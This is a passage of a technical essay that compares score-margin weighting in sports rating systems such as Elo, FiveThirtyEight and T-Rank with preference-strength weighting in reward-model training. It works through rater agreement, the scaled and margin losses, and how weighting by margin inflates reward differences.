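The slope of 0.0292 has a standard error of 0.0017, so margins clearly predict rematch results, but the effect of each point is small. Ten extra points multiply the odds of winning the return game by 1.34. A team that was tied at the end of regulation at home has a 35% chance of winning the return game away, and a team needs to win at home by about 21 points for that chance to reach 50%.

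Kvam and Sokol then converted s(x) into the chance of winning on a neutral court. They assumed that playing at home adds h points to a team's expected margin, so moving from its own court to its opponent's lowers that margin by 2h. The return game is even when a team wins at home by 21.3 points, so 2h = 21.3 and h = 10.7. The neutral-court chance is s(x + h), which simplifies to σ(0.0292(x − 10.7)).

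That home advantage looks far too large. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kvam and Sokol predicted results from their finished ratings, and playing at home counted as much as a rating lead of 0.000366, which is about 3.4 points by their own conversion.

The larger figure probably comes from attributing the whole margin of a home win to skill and home advantage, when a team that wins by 21 has usually been lucky too. If home advantage is 3.4 points and the return game is even, the team is 3.4 points better than its opponent. Its expected margin at home was therefore 6.8 points, and the other 14.5 were luck. Only about a fifth of the 17.9 points that home advantage doesn't explain carried over to the next game. Correcting for this moves the midpoint of the neutral-court curve from 10.7 points to 3.4 and leaves its slope unchanged.

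| Home margin | Wins return game away | Wins on neutral court (h = 10.7) | Wins on neutral court (h = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| 0 | 35% | 42% | 48% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| 20 | 49% | 57% | 62% |
| 30 | 56% | 64% | 68% |

The neutral-court figure is strictly the probability that the home team would win one more game, though Kvam and Sokol read it as the probability that the home team is better. The probability that the team is better is further from 50%, because better teams often lose.

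In their data, teams that narrowly won at home did about as well in the return game as teams that narrowly lost. About 35% of the 791 teams that won at home by 1 to 3 points also won the return game, compared with about 33% of the 713 that lost at home by 1 to 3 points. The difference is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Once the margin is known, knowing who won adds almost nothing, yet a win-loss record treats a one-point win and a one-point loss as opposite results.

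Kvam and Sokol imagined a voter who favours one team, picks one of its games at random, and then favours either team in that game with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one. The voter repeats this process, and a team's rating is the share of time the voter favours it. The team they rated higher won 277 of 378 games in six national tournaments, compared with 268 for Massey's ratings, 264 for Sagarin's and 262 for the Ratings Percentage Index (RPI), which uses only winning percentages. The advantage over the RPI is statistically significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), but the advantage over Massey's is not (p = 0.13).

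Kvam and Sokol suspect that their method did better partly because the others treat games only as wins or losses. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sagarin's ratings convert directly into point differences and did barely better than the RPI.

### Agreement between raters

Preference labels have no equivalent of a rematch, so researchers usually assess them by how far several raters of the same pair agree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted κ, which compares the squared distances between raters' answers with those expected by chance. Their raw κ of 0.489 means squared disagreement was about half the chance level. Removing outlying judgments and disputed pairs raised κ to 0.843, which accounts for most of its eventual rise to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890 with similar filtering.

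These figures don't show whether the strength of a preference is informative, because κ combines strength with direction. Two raters who answer −1 and 1 disagree about which response is better, while two who answer 1 and 3 differ only about how much better it is. κ penalises both disagreements equally, because each pair of answers is two steps apart on the scale.

The 0.90 correlation between the gaps raters stated and the differences between their ratings is also inconclusive, because the same people gave both. Raters consistently preferred one item in 45.5% of equally rated pairs, which is more useful evidence because it shows that several raters can share a preference too slight to appear in their separate ratings.

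In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined labels without this filtering. κ was 0.389 for gaps computed by subtracting HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared each MultiPref pair, either declaring a tie or choosing a response and saying whether it was slightly or significantly better. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one response while at least one strongly preferred the other. A large gap from one rater therefore doesn't guarantee that others even prefer the same response.

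Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements to find their causes. Factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unlike a basketball team's luck, which seldom lasts until the next game, a rater's dislike of long answers will probably persist and keep producing misleading rating gaps.

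### Accuracy by stated strength

Another indication is how often a reward model agrees with raters at each level of stated preference strength. In *Llama 2* (2023), the agreement rate for Meta's final reward models rises steeply with strength. The table shows each agreement rate p and the reward difference that would produce it under the Bradley-Terry model, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Raters' label | Helpfulness accuracy | Implied reward difference | Safety accuracy | Implied reward difference |
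|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 94.3% | 2.81 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 76.3% | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 55.3% | 0.21 |

Under this conversion, the four labels aren't evenly spaced, although Meta's margins rose in equal steps. For helpfulness, the step from "better" to "significantly better" is 0.70, more than twice either of the other two. The same label also corresponds to different amounts of agreement in the two tasks, and "significantly better" implies a reward difference twice as large for safety as for helpfulness.

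Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how reliable the labels are, because it also depends on the model. Suppose the model identifies the response most people prefer with probability m, a rater does so with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). The 60.9% accuracy on "slightly better" pairs could come from a perfect model and raters who are right 60.9% of the time, or from a model and raters who are each right 73% of the time. Meta reports, without giving figures, that human agreement is also higher on more distinct pairs, which suggests that at least part of the pattern comes from the raters.

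A reward model trained only on which response won doesn't reliably learn which pairs are close. Zhang and colleagues measured the average win probability that reward models gave to whichever response they favoured. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model averaged 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A Bradley-Terry model that they trained on MultiPref's majority labels averaged 0.79 and 0.66 respectively. The measure can't fall below 0.5, but 0.76 is far too high for a near-tie. Labels of preference strength could therefore supply information that these models lack.

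It is less certain whether raters' own statements of strength supply this information. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref with several measures of preference strength. Their method ranks groups of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model's reward differences to follow that order. It uses only the order, so it doesn't need a measure of how much larger one gap is than another. For stated strength, they ranked each annotator's comparisons separately so that a habit of choosing "significantly better" would not distort the result.

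Over 30 training runs, using stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the Bradley-Terry loss, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

The comparison somewhat favours agreement because agreement draws on four people's judgments of each pair. Stated strength had only two levels, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that an imbalance between the levels limited how many comparisons they could rank. Still, the result fits the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, a reward difference represents how widely raters agree, so a stated gap helps only as far as it predicts that agreement.

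### The re-annotation test

Kvam and Sokol's method can be adapted to preference labels. Two raters independently judge the same pair of responses, and the researcher records the first rater's gap and whether the second rater prefers the same response. Over many pairs, this gives s(m), the share of second raters who agree when the first states a gap of m. The second rater should see the responses in the opposite order in half the cases, so that position bias, the counterpart of home advantage, isn't mistaken for agreement.

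The curve's height at the smallest gap would show how informative the choice alone is, and the rise from there to the largest gap would show how much information the strength rating adds. If the curve were flat, there would be no reason to weight pairs by rating gap. If 65% of second raters agreed with choices marked "slightly better" and 85% with those marked "much better", the corresponding reward differences would be 0.62 and 1.73. A developer could use those percentages directly as soft labels.

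*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small version of the test in which people judge the same pairs twice. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons between answers written with and without access to their personal information. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) they had first rated "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had rated "slightly better". The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgments. Even with more participants, having the same person repeat a comparison would measure how stable a preference is, not whether other people share it.

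A larger study does compare different people. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used HelpSteer3-Preference pairs with at least three judgments and set aside one annotator's judgment. They kept the case if the other annotators agreed on which response was better, averaged the others' preference strengths, and checked whether the annotator they had set aside preferred the same response. Across a total of 7,165 judgments, agreement was 96.35% when the average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% when it was higher. Khorasani and colleagues caution that these figures apply only where the other annotators agree, and don't show how much confidence each label deserves.

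A more serious problem is that the 100% agreement follows from how Wang and colleagues filtered the dataset. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two steps. If two annotators answer 2, a third who prefers the other response must answer −1 or lower, which is at least three steps away, so the filter discards the pair. Disagreement can survive the filter only when the other two annotators both answer 1. Based on the published averages, about 1,750 judgments fall into that group, and 118 of them disagree. Agreement in that group is therefore about 93%, which is still too high because the filter also removed answers of −2 and −3.

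A fair test needs unfiltered labels. Zhang and colleagues have released individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those for response pairs on which annotators disagreed. They also tabulate how often each combination of preference strengths occurs when two annotators judge the same response pair, which is most of what the test requires. Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's 10,000 response pairs. Because four annotators can be paired in six ways, that dataset alone would provide about 60,000 comparisons between one annotator's gap and another's choice.

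## Discounting large wins

An analyst who uses score margins has to decide how much more a 30-point win should count than a 3-point win. In an Elo system, analysts usually multiply K by a weight that depends on the margin s. If the weight is s itself, the 30-point win counts ten times as much. Most sports systems that weight by margin use a weight that grows more slowly than s. Developers who use the scaled loss face the same decision when they assign numbers to "slightly better" and "much better", and some have chosen weights that grow faster than the labels do.

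### Logarithms, powers and caps

Paine (2015), in *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, reprints the formula that Nate Silver devised for FiveThirtyEight's American football ratings. The weight is ln(s + 1), and K is 20. Silver's reason is that a fifth touchdown is unimpressive when a team already leads 28–0. In the formula, a first touchdown worth seven points raises the weight from 0 to 2.08, while the fifth raises it from 3.37 to 3.58, about a tenth as much. The 1650-rated team that gains 3.8 points under plain Elo for beating a 1400-rated team gains 5.3 points if it wins by 3, 9.2 if it wins by 10 and 13.2 if it wins by 30. (FiveThirtyEight then reduces these gains with a separate correction for favourites.)

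For hockey, where K is 6, Paine gives the weight as 0.6686 ln(s) + 0.8048. Without the constant term, a one-goal win would not change the ratings, because ln 1 is zero. FiveThirtyEight also found no predictive value in distinguishing one-goal wins in overtime or a shootout from those in regulation time.

A power of the margin gives a milder discount. Silver (2025), in *How our SBCB ratings and NCAA tournament forecasts work*, uses (3 + s)^0.85 for college basketball. Most of the discount comes from the 3, which raises the weight of narrow wins relative to large ones. The exponent alone reduces the weight of large wins only slightly, because the 31st point of a margin still adds 78% as much weight as the fourth, compared with 14% under the football logarithm. Silver doesn't specify how the factor combines with the K of 38. A reader commented that multiplying them would give a 2000-rated team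 about 30 rating points for beating a 1500-rated team by 20, roughly the expected margin. The formula presumably also includes a scaling constant, which doesn't affect the comparison between large and small wins.

A hard cap counts every point up to a limit and none beyond it, as in the NCAA's former 10-point cap. Caps also compress the ratings. Torvik suggests in the *T-Rank FAQ* that his college basketball ratings show a wider spread between the best and worst teams than Ken Pomeroy's, probably because Pomeroy's use a heavier cap.

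The table compares the rules at margins of 3, 10 and 30 points, or 1, 3 and 6 goals in hockey. Each weight is divided by the weight for a small win.

| Rule | Small win | Middling win | Large win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin itself (points) | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Power, college basketball | 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Cap at 10 points | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Logarithm, American football | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
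| Logarithm, hockey | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Paine and Silver explain why the weights should flatten, but their descriptions include no test of one shape against another. Silver has also changed how he treats margins. The tournament forecasts updated ratings with undiscounted margins before 2025, and the later COOPER system returned to a linear margin.

### Why large margins may deserve less weight

One argument for discounting large wins is that their last points are weaker evidence about the teams. Silver notes that basketball teams often send in their reserves once a game is lopsided. Silver also gives the example of late free throws that make a close game look less close, but these affect small and medium margins, so discounting blowouts doesn't correct for them.

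In *A Computationally Intensive Ranking System for Paired Comparison Data*, Beaudoin and Swartz also cite emptied benches as a reason to discount large wins, and they reduce most direct meetings to a preference for one team. They prefer the home team if it wins by more than 3.5 points, their estimate of home advantage. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of college teams met in the 2015–16 season. For another 55%, they compare the two teams' margins against common opponents with no limit on size, so a 50-point win over a shared opponent still counts in full.

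Published results don't clearly show how quickly the value of a point declines. Kvam and Sokol fitted a logistic curve to rematches, which forces every point to add the same amount to the log-odds of winning the return game. The lack of decline in their curve therefore isn't evidence against discounting.

The other argument concerns the fitting method and would apply even if every point were informative. Many rating systems use a linear model, in which the predicted margin is r(A) − r(B) plus home advantage, and choose the ratings that minimise the squared errors. Each game then influences the ratings in proportion to its error. If a team expected to win by 10 wins by 60, that game has as much influence as five games in which the team beat the prediction by 10. This is appropriate if errors follow a bell curve, but if extreme results are more common than the curve implies, a few of them can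 distort the ratings. An analyst can then limit large margins, or minimise absolute errors so that each game has the same influence whatever the size of its error.

In work from 1977 and 2003, the statistician David Harville limited large margins within linear models. Beaudoin and Swartz describe the aim as removing any incentive to run up the score, but the limit also reduces the influence of extreme games. A simple version, truncation, replaces every margin above a limit c with c. This can penalise strong teams. If c is 24 and a team expected to win by 35 does so, the model records a win by 24, 11 points short of the prediction, and lowers the team's rating.

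Censoring avoids the problem by recording only that the team won by at least c. *Assessing Methods for College Football Rankings* (Gill and Keating, 2009) applies both treatments to major college football from 1930 to 2007 and classifies Harville's method as censoring. If the errors follow a logistic distribution and the margins are in matching units, the loss for a censored win is −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − c), which is the margin loss with m = c. Training a reward model with the margin loss therefore amounts to treating every label as a censored win, whereas a sports analyst censors only the large wins and uses the exact margin of every other game.

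Both concerns are weaker for preference labels. A scale that stops at "much better" can't produce an outlier twenty times the usual size, so a few extreme pairs will dominate the fit only if the developer gives them extreme weights. There is also little sign that the top of the scale is uninformative. In Meta's Llama 2 data, agreement between the reward model and raters rose most steeply between "better" and "significantly better".

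### Weights of 1, 2, 3 and weights of 1, 3, 10

NVIDIA's weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the scaled loss increase linearly with the label. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, began with the same weights. They had GPT-4o judge how much better the chosen response was in each of about 80,000 existing preference pairs, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model with the scaled loss. They then changed the weights to 1, 3 and 10 and reported better performance, but did not give scores for the two versions.

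Yang and colleagues' final model ranked first on RewardBench in December 2024 with a score of 95.1, but the new weights were only one of several changes. They also replaced the usual single output layer with two layers and averaged the parameters of two trained models. Before averaging, those models scored 94.3 and 94.4, about the same as the runner-up's 94.3, so averaging accounts for most of the lead. The contribution of the new weights is unknown.

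They justify the change by treating the scaled loss as a form of cross-entropy, in which the distribution of reward differences depends on the distribution of the labels. The labels do affect the speed of training, since a pair with weight 10 moves the model ten times as far in one step as a pair with weight 1. But the weight does not set a target for the reward difference, because it cancels out when raters state equal gaps.

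*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares the regular Bradley-Terry loss with a version with a margin. On a role-play test, the margin raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general preference pairs. These results suggest that a margin can help, but they don't compare different scales of weights.

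The steeper weights reduce precision. If the three labels are equally common, the "much better" pairs carry 50% of the total weight under 1, 2, 3 and 71% under 1, 3, 10. By a standard measure, a weighted dataset is equivalent to (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted examples, where w is the weight of each example. That is 86% of the original number for 1, 2, 3 and 59% for 1, 3, 10. The steeper scale is worthwhile only if the strong labels are reliable enough to make up for the lost precision.

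A convex scale, one that grows faster than the label, could suit preferences even though it wouldn't suit points. A points margin is already a measurement, so 30 points is ten times 3, whereas the labels 1, 2 and 3 only name ordered categories. If raters move up a category each time the difference in quality roughly triples, their labels behave like a logarithm of the difference, and weights of 1, 3 and 9 would reverse it. The top category also has no upper limit, so it can include differences far larger than the word "much" suggests. On this view, Yang and colleagues' weights are close to linear in the underlying difference, and their ratios nearly match those of undiscounted wins by 3, 10 and 30 points. A sports analyst who recovered the underlying difference might still discount it, because a larger difference isn't necessarily proportionally stronger evidence.

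A label's reliability is a better guide to how much weight it should get. When independent voters answer the same question, the best weight for each vote is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is that voter's chance of being right. Preference pairs are different questions, but they all bear on the same model parameters, so the rule is a reasonable approximation. With the agreement rates from Llama 2 as estimates of q, the weights for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are in the ratio 1 : 1.6 : 3.2 for helpfulness and 1 : 1.8 : 4.3 for safety. These ratios are mildly convex and much closer to 1, 2, 3 than to 1, 3, 10. In the helpfulness data, agreement was 60.9% for "slightly better" and 80.7% for "significantly better". Giving "significantly better" ten times the weight of "slightly better" would require it to be right 98.8% of the time.

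Those rates understate the raters' reliability, because some disagreements are the model's mistakes. Correcting for this weakens the case for steep weights. If the model and the raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, the helpfulness ratio would fall to 1 : 1.3 : 2.1. The square-root weights in AdaJudge are close to this, counting the top label about 1.7 times as much as the lowest. GPT-4o's labels might be more sharply graded than those of Meta's annotators, but Yang and colleagues give no agreement rates that would show it.

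Amini and colleagues compared shapes directly, though for required margins in DPO-style training and not for weights. On their film-review task with 5,000 pairs, they set the margin to the difference between two sentiment scores, the logarithm of that difference, or the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. All three did better than DPO. With the logarithm of the difference, the model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the original model, while with the unscaled difference it needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This favours the concave shape common in sport, and the classifier's scores are more like a point count than a coarse label. But the logarithm also gives near-ties a negative margin, which almost removes them from training, and the benefit could have come from this rather than from compressing large differences.

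A developer can estimate the spacing from data instead of choosing it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that existing margins and weights are not based on a model of how people assign labels. They use ordinal regression, in which thresholds divide the possible reward differences into intervals, one for each label. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model. The loss for the top label is −log σ(Δr − ζ), where Δr is the reward difference and ζ is the highest threshold. This is the margin loss with a learned margin. Intermediate labels have an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so training on a pair labelled "slightly better" reduces the reward difference if it is too large.

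Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaged over the six combinations, their best version scored 78.5 on RewardBench, compared with 76.8 for the scaled loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3, 75.4 for the margin loss and 73.8 for soft labels. It came first in three of the six, and the scaled loss came first in two. The results varied widely between base models. On HelpSteer2, the scaled loss scored 4.5 points lower than the margin loss with Llama and 5.1 points higher with Mistral. The 1.7-point average advantage is encouraging but could easily change with more runs. The comparison doesn't include weights of 1, 3 and 10.

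They also tested whether a model trained with fixed weights had learned the spacing anyway, by fitting thresholds to its finished reward differences. For the scaled loss, the fitted thresholds predicted the exact label on 10.9% of 448 test pairs, compared with 29.7% when the thresholds and the model were trained together. Random guessing among seven labels would be right about 14% of the time, so the fitting procedure itself may have worked badly. Still, the result does not support the idea that larger weights teach a model the size of each preference.

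### Discounting mismatches

T-Rank discounts large wins by a different rule, which takes account of who was playing. Torvik rates each college basketball team by its estimated chance of beating an average Division I team. When a team wins by more than 10 points and the two ratings are far enough apart, the game begins to count for less. At 20 points or more, its weight is

weight = 1 − 2 × (higher rating − lower rating − 0.5)

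If a team rated 0.80 beats a team rated 0.20 by 20 points, the ratings differ by 0.60, the discount is 2 × 0.10 = 20%, and the game gets 80% of its full weight. With ratings of 0.90 and 0.10, it would get 40%. A 20-point win between evenly matched teams keeps its full weight, whereas a cap or a logarithm would treat it the same as a 20-point win in a mismatch.

Torvik predicts games with the log5 formula, which is the Bradley-Terry model in another notation. A team rated 0.80 has 4 to 1 odds of beating an average team, and a team rated 0.20 has 1 to 4 odds. The stronger team's odds of beating the weaker are therefore 16 to 1, a 94% chance. In a reward model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln 16, or 2.77.

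The regular Bradley-Terry loss already discounts such a pair when the expected response wins. It scales each training step by σ(−Δr), which is 0.50 for an even pair and 0.059, or 12% as much, at a reward difference of 2.77. The table gives the T-Rank weight for a 20-point win and the size of the training step for the corresponding preference pair, each as a percentage of its value for an even match.

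| Ratings | Favourite's chance | T-Rank | Regular or scaled loss | Margin loss, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 90% | 100% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 94% | 80% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 99% | 40% | 2% | 21% |

T-Rank needs an explicit rule for discounting large wins because it averages each team's opponent-adjusted scoring rates, and a mismatch counts as much as any other game in an average. The Bradley-Terry loss has less need for such a rule because it uses only the result, and an expected result provides little information. Upsets produce nearly the maximum step under this loss, whereas T-Rank's formula, as Torvik states it, would discount a 20-point upset as heavily as a 20-point win by the favourite.

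The built-in discount depends on the reward model's own estimates. Early in training, when most reward differences are near zero, it hardly applies. Later, a model that is confident for a bad reason, such as a preference for long answers, will take small steps on pairs where the longer answer wins and large steps on pairs where it loses. The large steps are useful if the labels are sound, but a mistaken label on an obvious pair also gets almost the largest possible step.

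The scaled loss preserves the discount among pairs with the same label, but the weights can outweigh the discount between pairs with different labels. With a weight of 3, a "much better" pair gets a larger step than a "slightly better" pair with equal rewards until the "much better" pair's reward difference reaches 1.6. With a weight of 10, its step stays larger until the difference reaches 2.9, where the model already gives the preferred response a 95% chance of winning. Yang and colleagues' weights therefore direct much of the training towards pairs that the model has nearly learned.

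The margin loss weakens the discount even when all the labels are the same, because its extra training goes mostly to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Its percentages in the table look more like T-Rank's, but it always raises the preferred response's score, even when the model has already predicted the stated gap. In T-Rank, a game doesn't change the favourite's rating if the favourite wins by exactly the predicted amount, whatever the game's weight.

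## Why weighting by margin inflates favourites

FiveThirtyEight's logarithm limits how much a blowout counts, but any weight that grows with the score margin still inflates favourites' ratings. Favourites win more often than underdogs and also tend to win by more, so they gain more rating points than their chances of winning justify. Silver called this the autocorrelation problem, after the statistical term for a series' correlation with its own past values. In a rating system, it means that favourites' ratings drift predictably upwards.

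### Silver's correction

Silver explains the problem in a mock interview with the Elo system, which Paine reprints. If the Dallas Cowboys are rated 1550 before a game, the result will move their rating up or down, but on average it should still be 1550 afterwards. An analyst who expects it to be 1575 should have rated the Cowboys higher before the game.

This principle holds only if the Elo formula gives the true chance of winning. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) questions that assumption, since a rating can be wrong. An underrated team's rating should rise on average, because that is how Elo corrects its errors. But *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that once plain Elo has settled, its estimated chances of winning are right on average. The ratings usually remain slightly biased, because they keep fluctuating and the function that turns them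 into probabilities isn't linear.

To restore the balance, Silver multiplies the logarithmic weight by a correction that depends on the two ratings before the game:

correction = 2.2 / (0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating) + 2.2)

Suppose a team rated 1650 beats a team rated 1400 by 21 points. The logarithmic weight is ln 22, or 3.09, and the correction is 2.2/2.45, or 0.90, so the multiplier is 2.78. If the underdog wins by 21, the correction is 2.2/1.95, or 1.13, and the multiplier is 3.49. With K = 20, the favourite gains 10.6 rating points for a win, compared with 11.9 without the correction. The underdog gains 56.4, compared with 50.0.

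FiveThirtyEight's hockey ratings use the same formula with 2.05 in place of 2.2, according to Paine. Silver took the idea of using margins from the World Football Elo Ratings for national soccer teams, and thought those ratings might have the same flaw.

### Deriving the correction

Let σ be the favourite's expected result, and assume that it is also the favourite's true chance of winning. The favourite wins with probability σ and gains K(1 − σ) times the weight of the game. It loses with probability 1 − σ and drops Kσ times the weight. The expected change in its rating is therefore

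Kσ(1 − σ) × (mean weight when it wins − mean weight when it loses)

Plain Elo gives every game a weight of 1, so the difference is zero. With margin weights, the favourite's rating stays the same only if its wins and losses have the same mean weight.

Morse estimated those means from 18 seasons of professional football. After adding 65 points to the home team's rating for home advantage, Morse grouped games by rating difference and averaged ln(s + 1) separately for wins and losses. For a team with a rating lead of x, the mean was about 2.2 + x/1000 in wins and 2.2 − x/1000 in losses. Silver's correction multiplies the mean for wins by 2.2/(2.2 + x/1000) and the mean for losses by 2.2/(2.2 − x/1000). Both means become 2.2, so the expected rating change is zero at every rating difference.

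The table applies Morse's averages to uncorrected ratings with K = 20. Its last column gives the lead at which the drift would stop.

| True rating lead | Mean weight when favourite wins | Mean weight when underdog wins | Favourite's expected gain per game | Lead at which drift stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.9 | 116 |
| 250 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 290 |
| 400 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 1.3 | 464 |

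The drift stops because, as the favourite's lead grows, it gains fewer rating points from a win and loses more from a defeat. Every point the favourite gains comes from its opponent, so the league's average rating stays the same while the gap between strong and weak teams widens. When the true lead is 250 points, the inflated lead of 290 raises the favourite's predicted chance of winning from 81% to 84%. FiveThirtyEight converts 25 rating points into one football point, so the predicted margin also rises from 10 points to 11.6.

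In all three rows the inflation is about 16% of the true lead, so an analyst could get nearly the same predictions from the uncorrected ratings by shrinking every lead by 14%. This works because Morse's averages change steadily with the rating difference, but it would fail if some favourites ran up much larger scores than others with the same chance of winning.

Morse thought the derivation was incomplete because a factor of σ/(1 − σ) seemed to be left over. That factor is too large to ignore (4.2 at a lead of 250), but it comes from a mistake. Morse's integrals cover all possible margins, so the integral for wins equals the probability of winning times the mean weight in wins, and likewise for losses. Morse left out the two probabilities. Including them introduces a factor of (1 − σ)/σ, which cancels the leftover one.

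The fit is only approximate. Morse chose the lines by eye, though they were close to a least-squares fit, and the code published with the post draws them with a slope of 1/850 instead of 1/1000. With the steeper slope, Silver's correction would still remove about 85% of the drift at a lead of 250.

The correction depends only on the ratio of the slope to the average weight between equal teams. In the hockey version, for example, the constant 2.05 implies that the mean weight in wins rises by 1/2050 of its value between equal teams for each rating point. The constant can't itself be an average weight, because even a six-goal win has a weight of only 2.00 under the hockey formula.

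### The same bias in the scaled loss

The scaled loss multiplies a preference pair's loss by its rating gap, so it can inflate reward differences in the same way. The derivation that follows is original and doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B with probability p. The mean weight is a when they prefer A and b when they prefer B. With d for the reward difference, the expected loss is

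−p a log σ(d) − (1 − p) b log σ(−d)

Its derivative is zero when p a (1 − σ(d)) = (1 − p) b σ(d). Solving for d gives

d = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(a / b)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry value for the raters' actual choices, and the second is the bias. If 75% of raters prefer A, the correct reward difference is log 3, or 1.10. With a = 2.2 and b = 1.2, the learned difference is 1.70, which implies that 85% of raters prefer A. The same formula gives the last column of the football table.

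Raters judge most pairs only once, so p, a and b describe groups of similar pairs. If raters prefer the better-sourced answer three times in four, and state larger gaps when they do, the reward model will overestimate how often they prefer it.

Some inflation is likely even if raters don't tend to exaggerate their preference for popular choices. In the ordinal model that Afsharrad and colleagues use, each rater's impression varies around the true reward difference. Suppose that the thresholds for "better" and "much better" are 1 and 2, and that 75% of raters prefer A to B. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, votes for A have a mean weight of 2.08 and votes for B have a mean weight of 1.61, so minimising the scaled loss gives a predicted preference of 80% for A. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 raise this to 83%.

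The range of weights also limits the bias. With weights from 1 to 3, a/b can't exceed 3, so the reward difference is at most 1.10 too large. With weights from 1 to 10, it can be 2.30 too large, enough to turn 75% agreement into 97%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes its comparison loss as having a margin, but the formula is a scaled loss with weights from 1 to 10. A pair gets a weight of 10 if one response is labelled "good" and the other "bad", 3 if their quality labels are adjacent, and 1 if they match.

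### The margin loss inflates even with equal gaps

Equal gaps in both directions remove the bias from the scaled loss but not from the margin loss, as the earlier example with 81% agreement showed. With 75% agreement and m = 1, the margin loss's balance equation becomes u² − 2eu − 3 = 0, where u = e^d. The positive solution is u = 5.94, so the reward difference d is 1.78 instead of 1.10.

| Loss, when 75% of raters prefer A | Reward difference | Implied agreement |
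|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.10 | 75% |
| Scaled, equal mean gaps | 1.10 | 75% |
| Scaled, mean gaps of 2.2 and 1.2 | 1.70 | 85% |
| Margin, m = 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| Margin, m = 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

If raters split evenly and state equal gaps, neither loss creates a difference. When there is a majority, the excess approaches m plus a small negative constant that depends on p as the margin m grows. A developer who used one known margin throughout can recover the raters' odds from the learned difference d as σ(m + d) / σ(m − d). If the margin varies by label, the developer also needs to know the margins in both directions.

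### Equalising the weights

A developer could apply Silver's remedy directly to the scaled loss. They could train a first reward model with the regular loss and group held-out pairs by its reward difference. Within each group, they would calculate the mean rating gap separately for pairs where the rater agreed with the model and pairs where the rater disagreed. Dividing each training weight by the mean for its group and direction makes the average weight 1 in both directions. If the means are 2.2 for agreement and 1.2 for disagreement, a "much better" label gets a weight of 1.36 when it favours the model's choice and 2.5 when it goes against it. Strong labels still count for more than weak ones in the same direction.

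If several people judge each pair, a simpler solution is to keep every vote and give all the votes on a pair the same weight, such as the average size of the stated gaps in either direction. Then a equals b for each pair, and the weight changes how much the pair counts in the fit but not the reward difference that best fits it. This doesn't work if the developer has already merged the votes into one label, because the minority votes are gone.

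Some existing methods make similar corrections, though for other reasons. APLOT's margins shrink as the chosen response's lead in the model's scores grows, so expected results get smaller margins than upsets. AdaJudge gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which can overcorrect. If each pair's weight were simply the model's predicted probability that its label is wrong, and training treated that weight as fixed, the learned reward difference would be half the Bradley-Terry value. Predicting the margin instead of weighting by it also corrects the inflation.

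### When inflation matters

Inflation is harmless if the developer only needs to choose the better of two responses. A reward difference of 1.70 selects the same response as one of 1.10. Inflation is also harmless when picking the highest-scoring answer from a list, as long as it leaves the order unchanged. RewardBench accuracy also depends only on order, so a model trained with the scaled loss can score well there and still overstate agreement.

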